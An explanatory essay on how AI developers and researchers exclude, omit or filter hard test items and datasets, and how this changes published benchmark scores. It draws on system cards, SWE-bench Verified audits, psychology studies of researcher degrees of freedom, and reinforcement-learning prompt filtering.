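# How AI Developers Decide Which Hard Evaluation Data to Exclude or Leave Out of Reports

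## How test data can disappear before a result is published

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish many of the scores. Some tests measure skills, such as writing software or reading charts. Others measure whether a model could help someone break into a network or produce a pathogen, and whether it refuses such requests. Buyers use the scores to choose a product, and governments and outside researchers use them to judge risk. The developer usually runs the tests itself, so it also decides what to include in a score and what to leave out.

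A score is the number of items a model gets right divided by the number of items the developer counts, which is the denominator. A model that solves 45 of 50 puzzles scores 90%. If the developer excludes the five puzzles the model failed, the denominator falls to 45 and the score rises to 100%, though the model has not improved.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In ProgramBench, for example, a model must rebuild 200 programs without seeing the original code, and automatic tests score the copies. Developers report such scores in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which covers a model's capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

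An exclusion is the removal of an item, a run or a whole dataset from a score, such as dropping a question because its answer key is wrong, whether or not the report mentions it. An omission is leaving a result or an exclusion out of the published report, as when a developer drops a question without saying so or runs an entire test and doesn't report it. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, like a student seeing the answer key before the exam. Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reached that point with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in April 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge the company ran in all ten attempts.

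Many disputes over exclusions concern hard items, the ones that models often fail. Models can fail an item because it is difficult or because it is faulty, and telling the two apart takes work. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. At least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

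### One test from start to finish

A developer might use a benchmark of 100 practice challenges to test how well its new model can break into computers. In each challenge, the model must find a secret file on a deliberately weak machine. Developers seldom publish who decided which data to leave out, but the nature of the work suggests who usually could.

Data engineers can remove material months before the test, while they assemble the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company filtered its data to reduce personal information and used automatic classifiers to help keep out harmful material. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped every training example whose image matched one in an image-based test. The engineers at the imaginary company might delete web pages with solutions to the 100 challenges, which makes the test fairer. They might also delete hacking manuals,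 which probably makes the model worse at hacking, and readers couldn't tell from the final score that either deletion had happened.

The evaluation team, perhaps with the people who plan the launch, then chooses which benchmarks to run and which results to publish. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Lawrence Chan, points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o showed six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3. Suppose the imaginary team considered three hacking benchmarks and chose the one its servers already supported. Readers of the results would not know that the team had considered the other two.

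When engineers load the 100 challenges, they find that ten need network equipment the company's servers can't simulate, so 90 remain. Removing items at random need not distort the results. For BenchCAD, a test of writing code for industrial parts, Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 published files because it had previously found that the sample's score came within 0.01 of the full set's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten missing hacking challenges, however, are not a random sample, and they may well be the most realistic ones.

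Each remaining challenge gets one attempt, and six attempts crash before the model has done anything. The engineers can count the crashes as failures, repeat the attempts or discard them. This team discards them, leaving 84 results. The choice affects scores on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and web tasks with three attempts at each. Its public leaderboard counts empty runs as failures, and 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 runs were empty. Anthropic got scores roughly three points higher than the leaderboard's for Opus 4.8 and a sister model, and attributes the difference to the empty runs. The number of attempts can also change the result. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed at a simulated break-in when given 16 tries, but succeeded once when given 30.

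An automatic checker marks 63 challenges as solved by the imaginary model. That is 75% of 84, 70% of the 90 that the servers could host, and 63% of the original 100. Checkers also make mistakes. Anthropic warned that its Cybench figures might differ from earlier ones because its grading had marked some successful submissions as incorrect. Developers must also decide how to score an answer that a safety filter has blocked. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever its safeguards intervened. On several other tests, an older model finished the task instead, and its answer counted.

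Developers also choose which version of a model to test. They can use snapshots saved during training or a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. This choice can matter more than all the others. OpenAI reported that when the outside group SecureBio tested GPT-5's reasoning model on long biology tasks, the version with safeguards refused every prompt. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of the tasks, designing DNA fragments. Tests of dangerous abilities count a refusal as a failure, so a table that covered only the safeguarded version would have shown almost none of the model's underlying ability. The safety team at the imaginary company picks the helpful-only version for that reason.

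Finally, managers, lawyers and writers decide what goes in the public table, which here contains the benchmark's name and "75%". A finding can also be lost at this stage even when no data are removed. Chan discusses an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan bioweapons, a task the company divided into five subtasks. By Chan's account, the combined effect for people with some expertise was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI tested each subtask separately, applied a stricter significance threshold to each, and reported no significant effect.

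### The reasons developers give

Developers' published explanations for leaving something out fall into seven groups.

- The item is broken: Anthropic removed two tasks from an internal test of its hacking safeguards because they stopped working in a new, more secure test environment, and added seven others.
- The infrastructure cannot run it, which is why OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench.
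- The model may have seen it in training: Anthropic left out its result on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, after finding many of the images in its training data.
- The test is saturated: OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing an older refusal test on which its recent models were close to perfect.
- The model or its filters refuse: Anthropic printed no hacking scores for Fable 5.1 because its filters fired throughout those tests and handed the work to an older model.
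- The test costs too much effort for what it would add: Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not push the frontier.
- The content is hazardous: OpenAI kept parts of its internal report on biological safeguards private because attackers could use them.

All seven reasons can be good ones, but excluding data for these reasons can also benefit the developer. Readers cannot tell from the reason alone how much the exclusion changed the score.

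### What disclosure changes

If the imaginary developer had reported "75% (63 of 84; ten challenges not run, six attempts crashed)", a reader could work out that the score on all 100 challenges would be between 63%, if the model failed all 16 missing ones, and 79%, if it solved them all. A reader who sees only "75%" can't calculate this range or tell that any results are missing.

Anthropic gave this kind of detail for the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of law-firm work. It left out 16 of 1,251 tasks because of defects in their data, and Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 19.09% of the rest. Including the 16 would have put the score between about 18.8% and 20.1%, so the exclusion hardly matters. Anthropic also said it had identified the 16 before testing, when it could not have chosen them for their effect on the score. Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices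 that stay open after the results come in.

A developer that leaves out tasks helps readers more by stating its rule for excluding them than by stating only how many it excluded. On ProgramBench, Anthropic dropped the 34 tasks for which the original program itself scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. That rule doesn't depend on any Claude model's performance, and another team could apply it and compare lists. OpenAI was vaguer about MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. It plotted results for 30, which it called "the most interesting and diverse" of those under certain limits of size and time. Readers know that 45 competitions are missing but can't check how OpenAI made the selection.

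Disclosure helps readers less when an entire result is missing. Anthropic's readers know that the MMMU-Pro score for Mythos Preview is missing and why, but they still do not know the score.

### Which exclusions flatter a model

Which omissions make a model look better depends on the test. High scores on a test of skill help sales, so a developer gains by dropping items that the model failed. On a test of dangerous capability, dropping failed items makes the model look more dangerous, and the developer would have to drop items that it solved to make it look safer. A refusal test counts how many harmful requests the model turns down, so a developer gains by dropping the difficult prompts that the model failed to refuse.

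| Test of 100 items | Full score | Items dropped | New score | The model now looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding skill | 70 solved, 70% | 20 that it failed | 70 of 80, 87.5% | more skilled |
| Hacking, as a danger | 40 solved, 40% | 20 that it failed | 40 of 80, 50% | more dangerous |
| Hacking, as a danger | 40 solved, 40% | 20 that it solved | 20 of 80, 25% | safer |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90 refused, 90% | 8 that it answered | 90 of 92, 97.8% | safer |

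Real incentives are more complicated, because hacking ability is both a hazard and something a developer can sell. Anthropic reports the hacking scores of Mythos 5.1 as evidence about risk, and it also sells a tool that uses the same model to scan customers' code for weaknesses. Small shifts in a score matter most near a threshold. For example, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of them.

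Developers also make choices that lower their own scores. Anthropic noted that counting blocked tasks as zeros on OSWorld 2.0 probably lowered Fable 5.1's score, and OpenAI designed the replacement for its saturated refusal test to be harder.

The arithmetic in the table assumes that items do not affect one another, but sometimes they do. In a test of exploiting bugs in the Firefox browser, almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the two most exploitable bugs, so Anthropic ran a second version without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better on the second version. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet could identify the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly when those two were removed.

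### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything known about these choices comes from what developers publish and what outsiders can reconstruct. The most useful passages are often footnotes, captions and lists of corrections. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the MMMU-Pro score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. Two months later, its system card for Mythos Preview had no MMMU-Pro score. Anthropic explained the omission, but anyone comparing the two cards would have noticed it anyway.

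Outside testers can find things that no model card contains. When they ran Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model answered any prompt that the safety filters flagged, and only a separate log entry showed the switch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers had to search the logs and sort the tasks themselves to find out which answers came from Fable 5.

The discussions in which developers choose a subset of a test or drop a result almost never become public. Chan could only wonder whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the benchmarks missing from GPT-4o's announcement, and cautioned that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate. A result may be missing because a server crashed, because the developer sensibly judged the test to be bad, or because it wanted to hide something. The known examples come from companies that explain their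 exclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI appear often because they document so much, and this isn't evidence that they exclude more than their competitors.

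## What studies of undisclosed research choices have found

Researchers in other fields have simulated decisions about what to leave out of a result and asked their colleagues to admit to making them. Most of this work comes from psychology. A smaller body of work in machine learning is about dataset choice.

### How much four small choices can do

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) described an experiment in which 20 students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. By their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance is at work, and psychologists conventionally treat values up to 0.05 as significant.

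Three researchers set out to demonstrate something false, that hearing a song could change a person's birth date. Their report contained no untrue statement and met the journal standards of the time. They then published a full account, which showed that they had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a children's song. They had collected a dozen measures, including the ages of both parents and a guess about Canadian quarterbacks. They had also checked the results after roughly every ten students, without deciding in advance when to stop. The difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father, and the p-value without that adjustment was 0.33.

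Simmons and colleagues called such open choices researcher degrees of freedom. To see how much each one matters, they generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect and counted the false positives, the samples in which a researcher could still report a significant effect. A researcher with one planned test would get a false positive 5% of the time.

| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
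| None: one planned test | 5% |
| Measure two outcomes, then test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group, then add 10 more per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender or not, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All four choices together | 60.7% |

None of the four choices looks like misconduct, but together they give a researcher about the same chance of a false positive as running 18 independent tests on random data.

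Simmons and colleagues did not simulate the exclusion of observations, the choice closest to dropping test items, which is one reason they thought their figures might be too low. They also reviewed how about 30 articles in one psychology journal handled reaction times. Most of the researchers excluded responses that were too fast, but some used a cut-off of 100 milliseconds and others used 150, 200 or 300. Cut-offs for responses that were too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each cut-off is reasonable, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the result they hoped for. An AI developer has similar room when it decides how long a model may work on a task before the attempt counts as a failure.

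The simulations show what can happen when there is no effect and a researcher uses every option. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many articles have cited them as a sign that false positives are common in the published literature. The 60.7% figure can't establish that, because the share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the tested ideas were true and how often researchers behave like the simulated one.

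As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed six rules for authors, one of which requires those who eliminate observations to also report the result with those observations included. They doubted that publishing the raw data would be enough, because few readers would rerun the analysis, and a journal that let authors omit a condition from the article would presumably let them omit it from the data too. They also conceded that no disclosure rule reveals a study that its authors never publish. In a retrospective, *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) put the most weight on preregistration, in which researchers record what they will test, count and report before they see any result.

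### Bias without intent

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith can still reach a false finding like the one in the Beatles study.

Gelman and Loken argue that a test's error rate depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. The 5% error rate holds if the researcher fixes the whole analysis in advance, including the rules for excluding data. It doesn't hold if the researcher runs many analyses and reports the best one, which Gelman and Loken call fishing. They think most researchers instead look at the data, choose a sensible analysis and run it once, but would have chosen another sensible analysis if the data had come out differently. When critics raise the problem, these researchers correctly answer that they ran only one test, but the error rate depends on all the tests they might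 have run.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either result fits the theory, and the researcher never feels that they are searching for one.

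One of Gelman and Loken's published cases involves dropped test items. Petersen and colleagues had reported that the link between men's arm size and their opposition to redistributing wealth was stronger among men of high social status, though they had not found that men with bigger arms were more opposed overall. When they scored their American subjects on the questionnaire from their Danish study, the pattern was not significant. They noticed that two questions gave unreliable answers in the United States, perhaps because the questions described European-style market intervention. After they removed the two questions, the pattern became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may make perfect sense, but they object that it depended on the data. Rubin (2017), in a text also titled *the garden of forking paths*, describes the general case. A researcher keeps or drops an item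 depending on how it affects the scale's consistency in the current sample, so another sample from the same population could lead the same researcher to a different test.

A team that runs AI benchmarks can do this without noticing. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 items, 20 of which are faulty, and that it fails 12 of the faulty items and passes the other eight by luck. If the engineers review only the failures, they find 12 faulty items and justifiably remove them, which raises the score to 60 out of 88, or 68%. If they had also reviewed the successes, they would have removed all 20 faulty items and reported 52 out of 80, or 65%. The extra three points come from reviewing only the failures, and they appear even if nobody wants a higher score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on tasks that models often failed, although the company used the findings to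 retire the benchmark, not to rescore its models.

### How many researchers admit to it

In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec published a survey that tried to measure how common these practices are. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. The anonymous survey asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices. To encourage honesty in one group, the researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice and told them that a scoring formula would make the donation larger the more truthful their answers were.

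In the group with this incentive, 66.5% admitted failing to report all of a study's measures in a paper, and 43.4% admitted deciding whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on the results. Without the incentive, the figures were 63.4% and 38.2%. Only 1.7% of the group with the incentive and 0.6% of the group without it admitted falsifying data. People who had excluded data in this way mostly thought it defensible, rating it 1.61 on average on a scale where 0 meant "no" and 2 meant "yes". In a follow-up survey, psychologists rated the same ten practices whether or not they had engaged in them, and were much less forgiving.

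Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, object that these percentages count everyone who has used a practice at least once, so they don't measure how often researchers use it. They surveyed 1,138 German psychologists and asked those who admitted to a practice what percentage of their published findings it had affected. While 47% had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, Fiedler and Schwarz estimated that this had happened in only about 10% of findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who admitted to a practice was about five times the estimated share of findings it affected.

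They also think the original questions covered innocent behaviour. A careful researcher might answer "yes" to the question about exclusions after only checking how removing outliers changes a result. The rule that Simmons and colleagues proposed for exclusions requires the same check, because researchers must report the result both with and without the excluded data.

Fiedler and Schwarz's estimates have weaknesses too. They depend on people remembering how often they did something over a whole career, and Fiedler and Schwarz reworded seven of the ten questions, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Still, the distinction they draw between whether people have ever done something and how often they do it matters for AI companies. Learning that a developer has at some point dropped items after seeing a score would tell a reader little about how many of its published scores are affected,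 or by how much.

### Choosing the datasets

Machine-learning researchers usually test a new method against older ones on several datasets, and their main freedom is in choosing which datasets to use. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) showed that this choice can make a method look good even when it was designed to be bad.

Dau and colleagues' archive holds time series, which are measurements taken in sequence, such as a heartbeat trace. The task is to sort each series into the right category. A standard baseline compares a new series with the labelled examples point by point and copies the label of the closest one. Dau and colleagues wrote a fictional report that used real numbers to compare this baseline with a rival method called FQT on 20 datasets. FQT had a lower error rate on all 20, and on one of them it cut the rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

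FQT, or First Quarter Truncation, throws away the first 25% of every series and then applies the baseline. If a win means an improvement of at least one percentage point, FQT won on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive and lost or drew on the other 66. The fictional report had therefore used all 19 wins, plus one dataset where the gain was too small to count. The losses were also larger than the wins, and accuracy fell by 23 points on a set of medical images.

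Readers would probably have laughed at FQT once they learned how it worked. Dau and colleagues worry that many methods do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most, but that their inventors can make them sound more impressive. They quote published papers that used 11, 22 or 48 datasets from the archive without explaining the choice, though they are careful not to accuse anyone. They also praise a team that explained that it used 17 small datasets because its algorithm was slow. For several years, people could get access to the archive only if they informally pledged to test on every dataset. Some tested on a subset anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that a few did not cite the archive because they wanted to avoid drawing attention to this.

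In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how many real forecasting methods could be made to look better by choosing which datasets to report. They ran 13 methods, old and new, on 13 datasets, then searched for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. With three datasets, about 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could finish in the top three. With four, which they say is the number most studies report, 46% could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With six, 77% could still finish in the top three.

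The newer methods based on neural networks gained the most. One of them, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could present it as the best of all 13 methods by choosing six favourable datasets. The ranking of ETS, an older statistical method, varied much less. These percentages are upper limits, because they describe the most favourable of hundreds of possible selections (there are 715 ways to pick four datasets from 13). A researcher who picked datasets for convenience would mislead readers less often. Roque and colleagues did not measure how often researchers actually choose datasets this way.

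### Correcting for a choice nobody can see

If readers knew that a reporter had picked the best results, they could in principle demand stronger evidence. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) calculated how much stronger that evidence should be. They assume that a new algorithm's advantage over the old one varies randomly across datasets and averages zero. A reporter who can choose the best of 20 datasets then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding an improvement that is "significant" at the 5% level.

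Asking for more datasets does not help if the pool the reporter chooses from grows as well. The best 10 results out of 30 will by chance show an average advantage of about 1 standard deviation, while 10 results need to average only 0.52 to be significant. The best 100 out of 300 will also average about 1, but they need only 0.16. Komiyama and Maehara prove that with enough datasets a reporter can make a false claim even while publishing close to half of the pool. Roque and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but their pool stayed at 13, so each added dataset left fewer for the reporter to omit.

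The corrected p-value compares the published average with the best results that chance would produce from a pool of the same size. To calculate it, a reader must know how many datasets the reporter could have chosen from. Readers seldom know this, and a company that shows five benchmarks at a product launch does not have to say how many it ran. The correction also rejects many real but modest improvements from honest reporters, because it is calculated as if they had picked their best results.

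Komiyama and Maehara prefer to let reporters publish and have an inspector check afterwards. The inspector runs the same comparison on randomly chosen datasets and tests whether the published results are suspiciously better than the inspector's own. They tried this on 66 real datasets with two standard algorithms, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, of which the trees performed better on average. By choosing the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, a reporter could claim the opposite with a p-value of about 0.003. An inspector using five random datasets detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. The inspector can do this without knowing what the reporter left out, but must run both algorithms and draw from an agreed pool of datasets.

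### Evidence from language models

Researchers have begun to look for similar problems in work on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) blame inflated claims about AI on a range of questionable practices, citing a 2024 paper on the subject by Leech and colleagues. They describe how evaluators can choose which rival models to compare theirs with and which benchmarks to report. Evaluators also usually rescore the rival models themselves, which gives them another way to make their own model look better.

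Stoltz and colleagues report that in 2025 Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers, each of which had found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, improved a model's reasoning. Chandak and colleagues found that the papers had reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other sources had, and that the gains disappeared when measured against the higher scores. The low scores need not have been deliberate, as Stoltz and colleagues note that the wording of a prompt, a limit on length or a program that misreads correct answers can all lower a model's score.

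Selecting which questions to count can change results more when models with similar accuracy disagree on individual questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) measured this disagreement on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

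Two models with equal scores can fail different items, so whoever removes items can decide which model scores higher. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 items, including ten that the other fails. Removing the ten that only B solved gives A 70 out of 90, or 78%, and B 60 out of 90, or 67%. The largest gap that can be created this way shrinks as scores rise, because the models have fewer items on which they can differ. Two models that both score 95% can differ on at most 10% of items.

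Yang and Wang also treat the choice of model as a researcher degree of freedom. They had eight language models, instead of human markers, mark pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of marks showed that the programme worked, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 with the human marks. Developers face the same choice when they use one model to grade another's answers.

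### Where the comparison with psychology holds

Gelman and Loken's argument applies equally to an engineer who drops a test item, whose position is much the same as that of a psychologist who drops a participant. Both can decide after seeing the results, both can usually find a defensible reason, and their readers see only the data that remain.

The error rates from psychology do not apply to benchmark scores. A psychology experiment often tests whether an effect exists at all, so a false positive is a definite mistake. A benchmark score estimates how much a model can do, and an exclusion changes that estimate by some number of points, so benchmark scores have no equivalent to the 60.7% false-positive rate reported by Simmons and colleagues. The closest match is a claim that one model is the best, the kind of claim Roque and colleagues tested.

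Noise also matters less in many model evaluations. The simulated experiments had 20 people per group, whereas a benchmark may have thousands of items, and a developer can run it again. Chance would not explain a 20-point lead on a thousand questions, for example. Gelman and Loken themselves say that forking paths do little harm when differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

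Choosing among datasets is different because it does not rely on luck. TCN really is good at some forecasting problems, so anyone who repeats the test on the same six datasets will get the same favorable result. That would seem to confirm the selective comparison, whereas repeating the Beatles experiment would expose its error. A checker has to test on other datasets, as Komiyama and Maehara's inspector does. Outsiders can do this for a released model and public benchmarks, but not for a private safety test or a version of the model that the developer never released.

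Psychology also has journal editors and reviewers, whom Simmons and colleagues relied on to enforce their rules. They reasoned that an author who must list every measure can hide one only by writing something false, which could end a career. Medicine has public registries of clinical trials for a similar purpose. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can refuse to publish a card until it lists every measure.

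## Selecting training and test examples by difficulty

Developers can select examples by difficulty long before they have a score to report. During training, they may skip problems that a model can't yet solve. When they build a test, they may drop tasks that look unfair, or keep only those that earlier models got wrong. They have good technical reasons for all of these choices, but each choice changes what a later score means.

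### Why training skips problems the model always fails

Developers train models in maths and coding largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer to set the reward. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an "advantage", a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

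advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
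|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from either group, although each takes just as much computation to produce as a group with mixed results.

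Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) addressed this waste in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their "dynamic sampling" discards every group in which the answers are all right or all wrong, then draws more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. When they added it as the last of several changes, their model's score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 42 to 50. The gain is large, but it comes from one model and a contest of 30 problems.

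This rule often removes hard prompts from training even when the model can sometimes solve them. A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and at a success rate of 1% the probability rises to 92%. At 50%, the chance that all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong is below 1%. In DAPO, discarded prompts stay in the pool and may be sampled again after the model has improved, but a team that filters its prompts only once, before training starts, removes the hard ones permanently.

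Discarding an all-wrong group doesn't itself remove anything the model would have learned from, because the standard formula would have given that group no weight anyway. But the model might learn from the group under a different formula. In *No Prompt Left Behind* (2025), Le, Jeon, Vu and colleagues penalised wrong answers even when the whole group was wrong, and rewarded right ones even when the whole group was right. Across six maths benchmarks, their method raised accuracy by up to 8.61 points over the standard method, and it also beat methods that filter such prompts out. The discarded prompts were therefore useful for training, at least in maths.

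There is also some evidence that this kind of training mostly strengthens abilities a model already shows occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after it. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. This is consistent with training that gets no signal from problems the model always fails. However, the study did not isolate the effect of filtering, and its result concerns the models and training recipes of early 2025.

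A model may also fail a training prompt every time because the answer key is wrong. Filtering out the prompt is then useful, since rewarding a wrong answer would do harm. Developers can't tell a bad key from a hard problem by the success rate alone, so somebody has to read the prompt. Outsiders seldom learn how many prompts of either kind a company dropped. The account of training data in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, mentions filters for quality, personal information and harmful content, but gives no figures on difficulty.

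### Examples that people disagree about

Developers use safety classifiers, models that sort messages into harmful and harmless, to block answers or clean training data. A classifier learns from messages that people have labelled, and people often disagree on how to label the hard ones. The developer can use the majority label, record the split, or drop the message. Dropping it makes the remaining data cleaner but leaves the classifier with fewer examples near the line between harmful and harmless, where it most needs them.

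In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli and colleagues (2021) measured how such choices affect detectors of offensive language. They collected five judgments on each of about 10,000 English tweets and sorted the tweets by whether the annotators were unanimous, split four to one, or split three to two. They then trained and tested classifiers on different groups. The level of agreement strongly affected performance, and classifiers did much worse on tweets that had divided the annotators. They argue that such disagreement does not necessarily come from careless annotation, and they want future datasets to include more ambiguous cases, especially in test sets.

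A developer that drops disputed messages from both the training and test data won't see the errors its classifier makes on them. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of 800 clear messages and 60% of 200 disputed ones would score 95% on the clear messages alone but 88% on all 1,000.

Majority voting can have a similar effect without removing any examples. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou, Patel and colleagues compared a toxicity classifier with the stable opinions of individual annotators instead of a single combined label. The same classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The higher score had been calculated as if annotators who disagreed were unanimous.

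### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI built one of the best-known coding tests, it discarded a task if even one of three reviewers objected.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from reported problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must fix the problem. The project's own tests, which the model can't see, then check its solution. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions.

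In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user had reported that the software ignored a certain setting. The hidden test passed only if the software warned that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a later discussion. A model could therefore fix the reported problem sensibly and still fail.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own, an ability it tracked as a possible danger. Broken tasks would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people on each. They rated how unclear the problem description was and how unfair the tests were, each from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or higher on either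 scale. Reviewers could also flag other serious faults.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 539. From these it chose 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random. It also published the reviewers' labels so that others could report scores on the 196 "easy" tasks, estimated to take under 15 minutes each, and the 45 "hard" tasks, estimated to take over an hour each.

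The hard subset is small, even though OpenAI tried to keep long tasks. Reviewers had judged that about 377 of the original 1,699 tasks (22.2%) needed an hour or more. If the subset's 45 tasks are nearly all the long tasks that survived, then about 12% of long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of shorter ones. A long task has more requirements, so its description is more likely to omit one and its tests are more likely to require an unstated detail. The test ended up easier, even though the reviewers may have been right about every task they rejected.

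On the new set, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of tasks, up from 16% on the original. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of this, so OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated time. Scores rose within bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. They would have stayed the same if the filter had only shifted the mix. This is decent evidence that the filter removed unfair tasks, but it isn't conclusive. The bands are wide and the times are guesses, so the removed tasks may have been the harder ones within each band.

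A rough calculation also suggests that many of the discarded tasks were possible. If the 500 are typical of the tasks that survived, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded ones to reach 16% overall. OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous". Each task needed three clean reviews, so if each reviewer wrongly objected to one fair task in five, only 51% of the fair tasks (0.8³) would get through.

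### What the 2026 audit found

Even this strict filter let many faulty tasks through. By early 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. It published its answer in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They judged that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test for the code checker Pylint loaded a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the task description. In another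 26, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. In one of these, from the algebra library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three reported problems but the description covered only one. The other seven had various other faults.

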